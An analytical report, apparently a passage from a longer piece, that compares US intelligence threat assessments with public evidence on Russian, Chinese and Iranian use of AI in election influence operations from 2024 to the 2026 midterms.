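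Gabbard was still interested in elections. She was present at an FBI raid on an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, which was at the center of Trump's false claims about fraud in 2020. She told the committee that she had only observed. A US official had earlier said that she met the White House chief of staff and the homeland security secretary that year to discuss election security. Her attention to how Americans run their elections makes it harder to explain the silence about foreign threats as an accidental omission. It was most likely a deliberate political choice, though no public document shows who made it.

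At the hearing, Gabbard also left out a politically awkward judgment from her prepared remarks. In the version published with ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she stated that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its uranium enrichment since the American bombing of June 2025. She told Warner that time was running long, and he accused her of skipping the parts that contradicted the president.

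In the foreword, the National Intelligence Council again offered policymakers more information in a classified setting. Warner complained that the agencies had not responded to his committee's requests for briefings on foreign election interference.

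## Do the assessments match what was observed?

There is good evidence that foreign states used AI, patchy evidence on whether it made their operations cheaper or larger, and little evidence on whether it changed anyone's opinion or vote. Much of this evidence comes from ODNI itself, which published short election security updates throughout the 2024 campaign. These updates are more specific about AI than the annual assessments before and after them.

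### What the agencies reported during the 2024 campaign

The fullest official account of AI in foreign influence operations is ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), published 45 days before the vote. ODNI reported that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than Iran or China, but did not rank those two. It also noted that Russia had released and spread its material to varying degrees, so some of it may have reached almost nobody.

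| Country | AI use that ODNI described in September 2024 | AI in influence operations in the 2025 annual edition |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Text, images, audio and video about the election, including content about prominent Americans | "Highly-capable" deepfakes, with no mention of elections |
| Iran | Social media posts and fake news articles for US voters, in English and Spanish | None |
| China | News anchors and profile pictures, used to stir up divisive issues | The same example, plus forecasts of wider use |

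The annual reports left out AI use that the agencies had already made public. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) mentions Iran's use of AI to help publish fake articles. KTVZ reported that an ODNI official gave Spanish-language content about immigration as an example.

ODNI's mid-September update also gave the Chinese news anchors as an example of AI used for China's broader influence work, "but not for any specific operations targeting U.S. election outcomes". ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) reports that China did try to influence some congressional races, particularly where it thought a candidate threatened its interests over Taiwan, but does not mention AI.

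ODNI wrote in mid-September that AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. One official called it "an accelerant rather than a revolutionary tool", according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia using AI ‘quickly and convincingly’ to interfere with US election*. ODNI thought the risk depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in AI tools without being detected, build sophisticated models of their own, and target and distribute the resulting content well.

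Some of the most damaging fakes didn't need AI. The agencies judged that Russian influence actors had staged a video in which a woman claimed that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had hit her with a car and driven off. They also blamed Russia for altering videos of Harris's speeches. They classed both cases as using less sophisticated methods or using AI to enhance existing footage.

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) blamed Russia for fabricated claims that Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, had broken the law earlier in his career. Analysts had found signs of manipulation in the related files, but ODNI did not say that AI was involved. It expected some of the foreign posts in the last two weeks before the election to be AI-generated or AI-enhanced.

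### Russia was already using AI on Americans

The 2024 assessment, which had an information cut-off of 22 January 2024, said Russia "may use" generative AI to reach Western audiences. At least two Russian operations had already done so by that date.

The first became public in July 2024, when the Justice Department announced it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X. They belonged to a network of false personas, many posing as Americans. A deputy editor-in-chief of RT had organized the development of the software behind it. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up an organization with the Kremlin's approval and funding, and its members had access to the network. The FBI and its Dutch and Canadian partners identified the software as Meliorator in *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity*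 (2024).

AI helped to create the fictitious profiles, but the messages were often old-fashioned. In three of the four examples the department published, a supposed American posted a video of Vladimir Putin talking. The examples date from October and November 2023, and one was a reply to a candidate for federal office. The department did not report how many people saw them.

The second operation was DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) traced the site's adoption of AI to 20 September 2023. Until then, the site had mostly copied articles from other sites. Afterwards, it used a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some of the operators' instructions leaked into the published text, including a note that an article favored Republicans and Trump.

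The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, a month before the assessment's cut-off. The agencies may not have known about the X accounts by January, or may have wanted to protect an investigation, but the findings about DC Weekly were already public. "May use" was therefore too weak when ODNI published it.

The firmer claim, that Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes", fits ODNI's September update, which described Russian AI images, audio and video. The description "highly-capable" in the 2025 edition is harder to check because ODNI did not identify any deepfakes in either document.

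### China: a good fit for "experimenting", a weaker one for "fields"

Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, a China-based operation used deepfake videos to promote hoaxes, such as a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, reports that Microsoft called this the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. The information cut-off for the 2024 assessment came nine days after the vote, so its description of China as "experimenting with generative AI" was accurate but mild.

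Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network of fake accounts, best fits the American news-anchor example. It was using AI-generated news presenters by early 2023, and some of its accounts posed as American voters in 2024. But ODNI never named the campaign in its example, so the match is an inference from similar techniques and subjects.

Less public evidence supports the 2025 edition's assumption that China "fields AI" in its influence work. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) describes Chinese government entities working with a technology company to produce content more efficiently for covert operations. That looks like a move toward routine production, although ODNI did not say that the company supplied AI. None of these cases involves the Chinese army, so they are not evidence for or against the judgment that the army "probably plans to use" language models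 for deception.

### Did AI make operations larger, cheaper or harder to detect?

DC Weekly is the best-documented case because it operated both before and after adopting AI. Wack and colleagues analyzed 22,889 articles that it published between April and November 2023. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated any increase, so they compared the AI period with the months before the slump. Daily output was still 2.4 times as high in the AI period.

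The content changed too. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and a higher value means a more even mix of topics. Because this is an average over single articles, it is more direct evidence of a change within the typical article than of a wider range of topics across the site. Articles also mentioned guns and crime more often, even after the researchers accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

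Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring people. They also had no data on spending. Greater output makes a lower cost per article likely, but nobody outside the operation has seen its financial records.

Using a language model both helped and hindered concealment at DC Weekly. Before the switch to a language model, a web search for a sentence from the site could turn up the original article, but afterwards it found nothing because the wording was new. However, the leaked instructions revealed that a language model had written the text and what slant the site's operators wanted.

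Research in Asia supports the claims about reach and concealment more generally. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same title, examined the use of AI to shape opinion in Taiwan and India. It found that AI saved effort in communicating across languages and media, and helped propagandists evade human and automated detection. Deception was not the main reason for using AI, and Indian creators often made their use of it obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

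Reports from AI companies show similar uses by foreign states. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, summarized the latest ones:

- In October 2026 OpenAI reported that a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hire unwitting staff, as part of a campaign against Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.
- OpenAI also found Iranian actors polishing articles and pitches to editors, mainly about the Iran war and sometimes about US politics. About a dozen online outlets published the results.
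- In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had disabled accounts that used its Claude model to produce and distribute content for Russian state media. Some of it spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before that country's 2025 elections.

In these cases, operators used AI for administration and sales as well as writing, which is a broader use than the deepfakes and fake articles described in the annual assessments. But a company can report only what it detects on its own service, so it would not see an operator who downloads a model and runs it privately.

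Propagandists do not always find AI worth using. In August 2024, Microsoft's analysts observed that nearly all the actors they tracked had tried to use it, but many had since returned to simple edits, misleading captions and false news logos, according to the Atlantic Council (2024).

### Did it change opinions or votes?

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Readers found the GPT-3 articles highly persuasive. When a person edited the instructions or selected the best output, the GPT-3 articles could be as persuasive as the propagandists' articles under some conditions.

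Wack and colleagues ran a similar test with real DC Weekly articles. They randomly chose ten about the war in Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

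AI therefore seems to have increased the amount of propaganda without making each article noticeably more or less convincing. The experiment measured agreement immediately after people read an article they were paid to read, so it cannot show how many Americans came across DC Weekly on their own, or whether any of them voted differently.

The site's greatest known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Members of Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. But this story was one of the operation's carefully crafted inventions, while the rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look like a real newspaper. It is therefore difficult to say how much AI contributed to the story's success.

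Counts of AI incidents across many elections have a different weakness, because many of the incidents have no known source. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organization in Switzerland, collected media reports of AI use in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents. Foreign actors produced 20 percent of them and domestic candidates and parties produced 25 percent, while 46 percent had no known source. The foreign share could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds.

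IPIE (2025) classed 69 percent of incidents as harmful, but this reflects how reports portrayed them, and journalists are more likely to cover alarming cases. It also acknowledged that the specific impact of AI on an election remains difficult to measure. A smaller review of 78 election uses of AI in 2024, summarized in CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, found no deceptive intent in 39.

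US agencies completed a classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025. People familiar with it said that the agencies had found no evidence of successful foreign interference and that Russia's influence campaign was the most significant (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). The agencies use "interference" for actions that target the voting process, so this finding does not rule out that Russian propaganda persuaded some voters.

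British researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security found no "conclusive evidence" that foreign-backed or AI-enabled misinformation had swayed the US election result, Euronews (2024) reported. Romania's presidential election, often cited as a counterexample, does not by itself show that AI changed a result. In December 2024, the country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round after Romanian intelligence suggested that a "state actor" had orchestrated a social media campaign, which is an allegation of coordinated promotion.

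### The 2026 midterms

According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the agencies told lawmakers in a classified report in October 2026 that Russia was using AI to spread disinformation about the midterms. The annual assessment seven months earlier had left out foreign threats to US elections. Senator Warner and Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described the classified report to Politico. The agencies had found no proven Russian attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks.

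Drozdiak's sources gave a ranking similar to the 2024 assessment's, with Russia the most aggressive and China and Iran also active. China concentrated on races that mattered to its relations with the United States, and Iran on undermining faith in elections. Independent researchers have published much more about Russian operations than about the other two countries', so the 2025 forecast that China would grow bolder as it used more AI has largely not been tested against public evidence.

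In early September the monitoring project Bot Blocker warned that the Russian network Matryoshka was spreading deepfakes in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. Fake engagement had inflated the clips' view counts. Meduza reported that some gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts.

The other network was Storm-1516, which researchers have linked to Russian military intelligence. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. One post passed 1.3 million views. Some of those views may also be fake, but the video clearly spread further than the celebrity clips.

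Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, attributed the Talarico video and another about Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, to Storm-1516. The accounts that shared them had shared the network's earlier material. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the Talarico video but called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The network was still making crude fakes as well as good ones two years after the staged Harris video.

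The false accusation in the Talarico video also spread through chatbots, a route that none of the annual assessments of 2023 to 2025 had mentioned. Almost a day after the video's release, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, described this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Chatbots are especially vulnerable in the first hours of a story, before reliable reports exist. Brandt thought that Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident.

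### How much does low engagement prove?

Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that people overestimated AI's influence on election results. They say the large effects many had predicted for 2024 did not appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. The evidence from that year largely supports them. The best-known Russian video about Harris was staged, and nobody has shown that an AI fake decided a national election.

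Critics reply that failed operations reveal little about what better tools can do. DC Weekly's leaked notices named GPT-3, a model OpenAI first released in 2020, so even the most careful field study measured an old technology. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks disinformation, told Drozdiak that AI agents can now run a whole campaign, from researching targets to distributing content. The Atlantic Council noted that smaller races with little national coverage may be less resilient than a presidential contest. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of AI models based on real state propaganda, cites experiments in which AI-generated content shifted people's attitudes at scale.

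ODNI's three conditions from 2024 are useful for judging this reply. Foreign operators can clearly use commercial AI tools effectively, even if companies catch some of them, and Russia built its own software for creating personas. Distribution was the weakest point, and Matryoshka's clips suggest it still is for many operations, but the Talarico video reached a large audience within a day. The skeptics are probably right about 2024, though their evidence is a weak basis for predictions about 2028.

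Votes may also be the wrong measure of an influence campaign's effect. Existing research suggests that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people see a particular candidate, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). ODNI had judged that creating such doubt was one of Moscow's main objectives. An influence campaign could achieve that objective without changing any votes, and the damage would be hard to separate from everything else that makes Americans distrust their elections.

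Public evidence cannot show how many votes AI propaganda changed. Researchers would need to know who saw a fake and how those people would otherwise have voted, and ballots are secret. The evidence also cannot show how well concealment works, because outsiders can study only exposed operations. DC Weekly, for example, might have looked like an ordinary partisan website for longer if its operators had proofread their articles.

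Detection has also changed since 2024. The administration has dismantled both the Foreign Malign Influence Center and the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry weakened before the midterms. If fewer operations are publicly reported in the next few years, it will be difficult to tell whether foreign states are running fewer or fewer people are looking for them.
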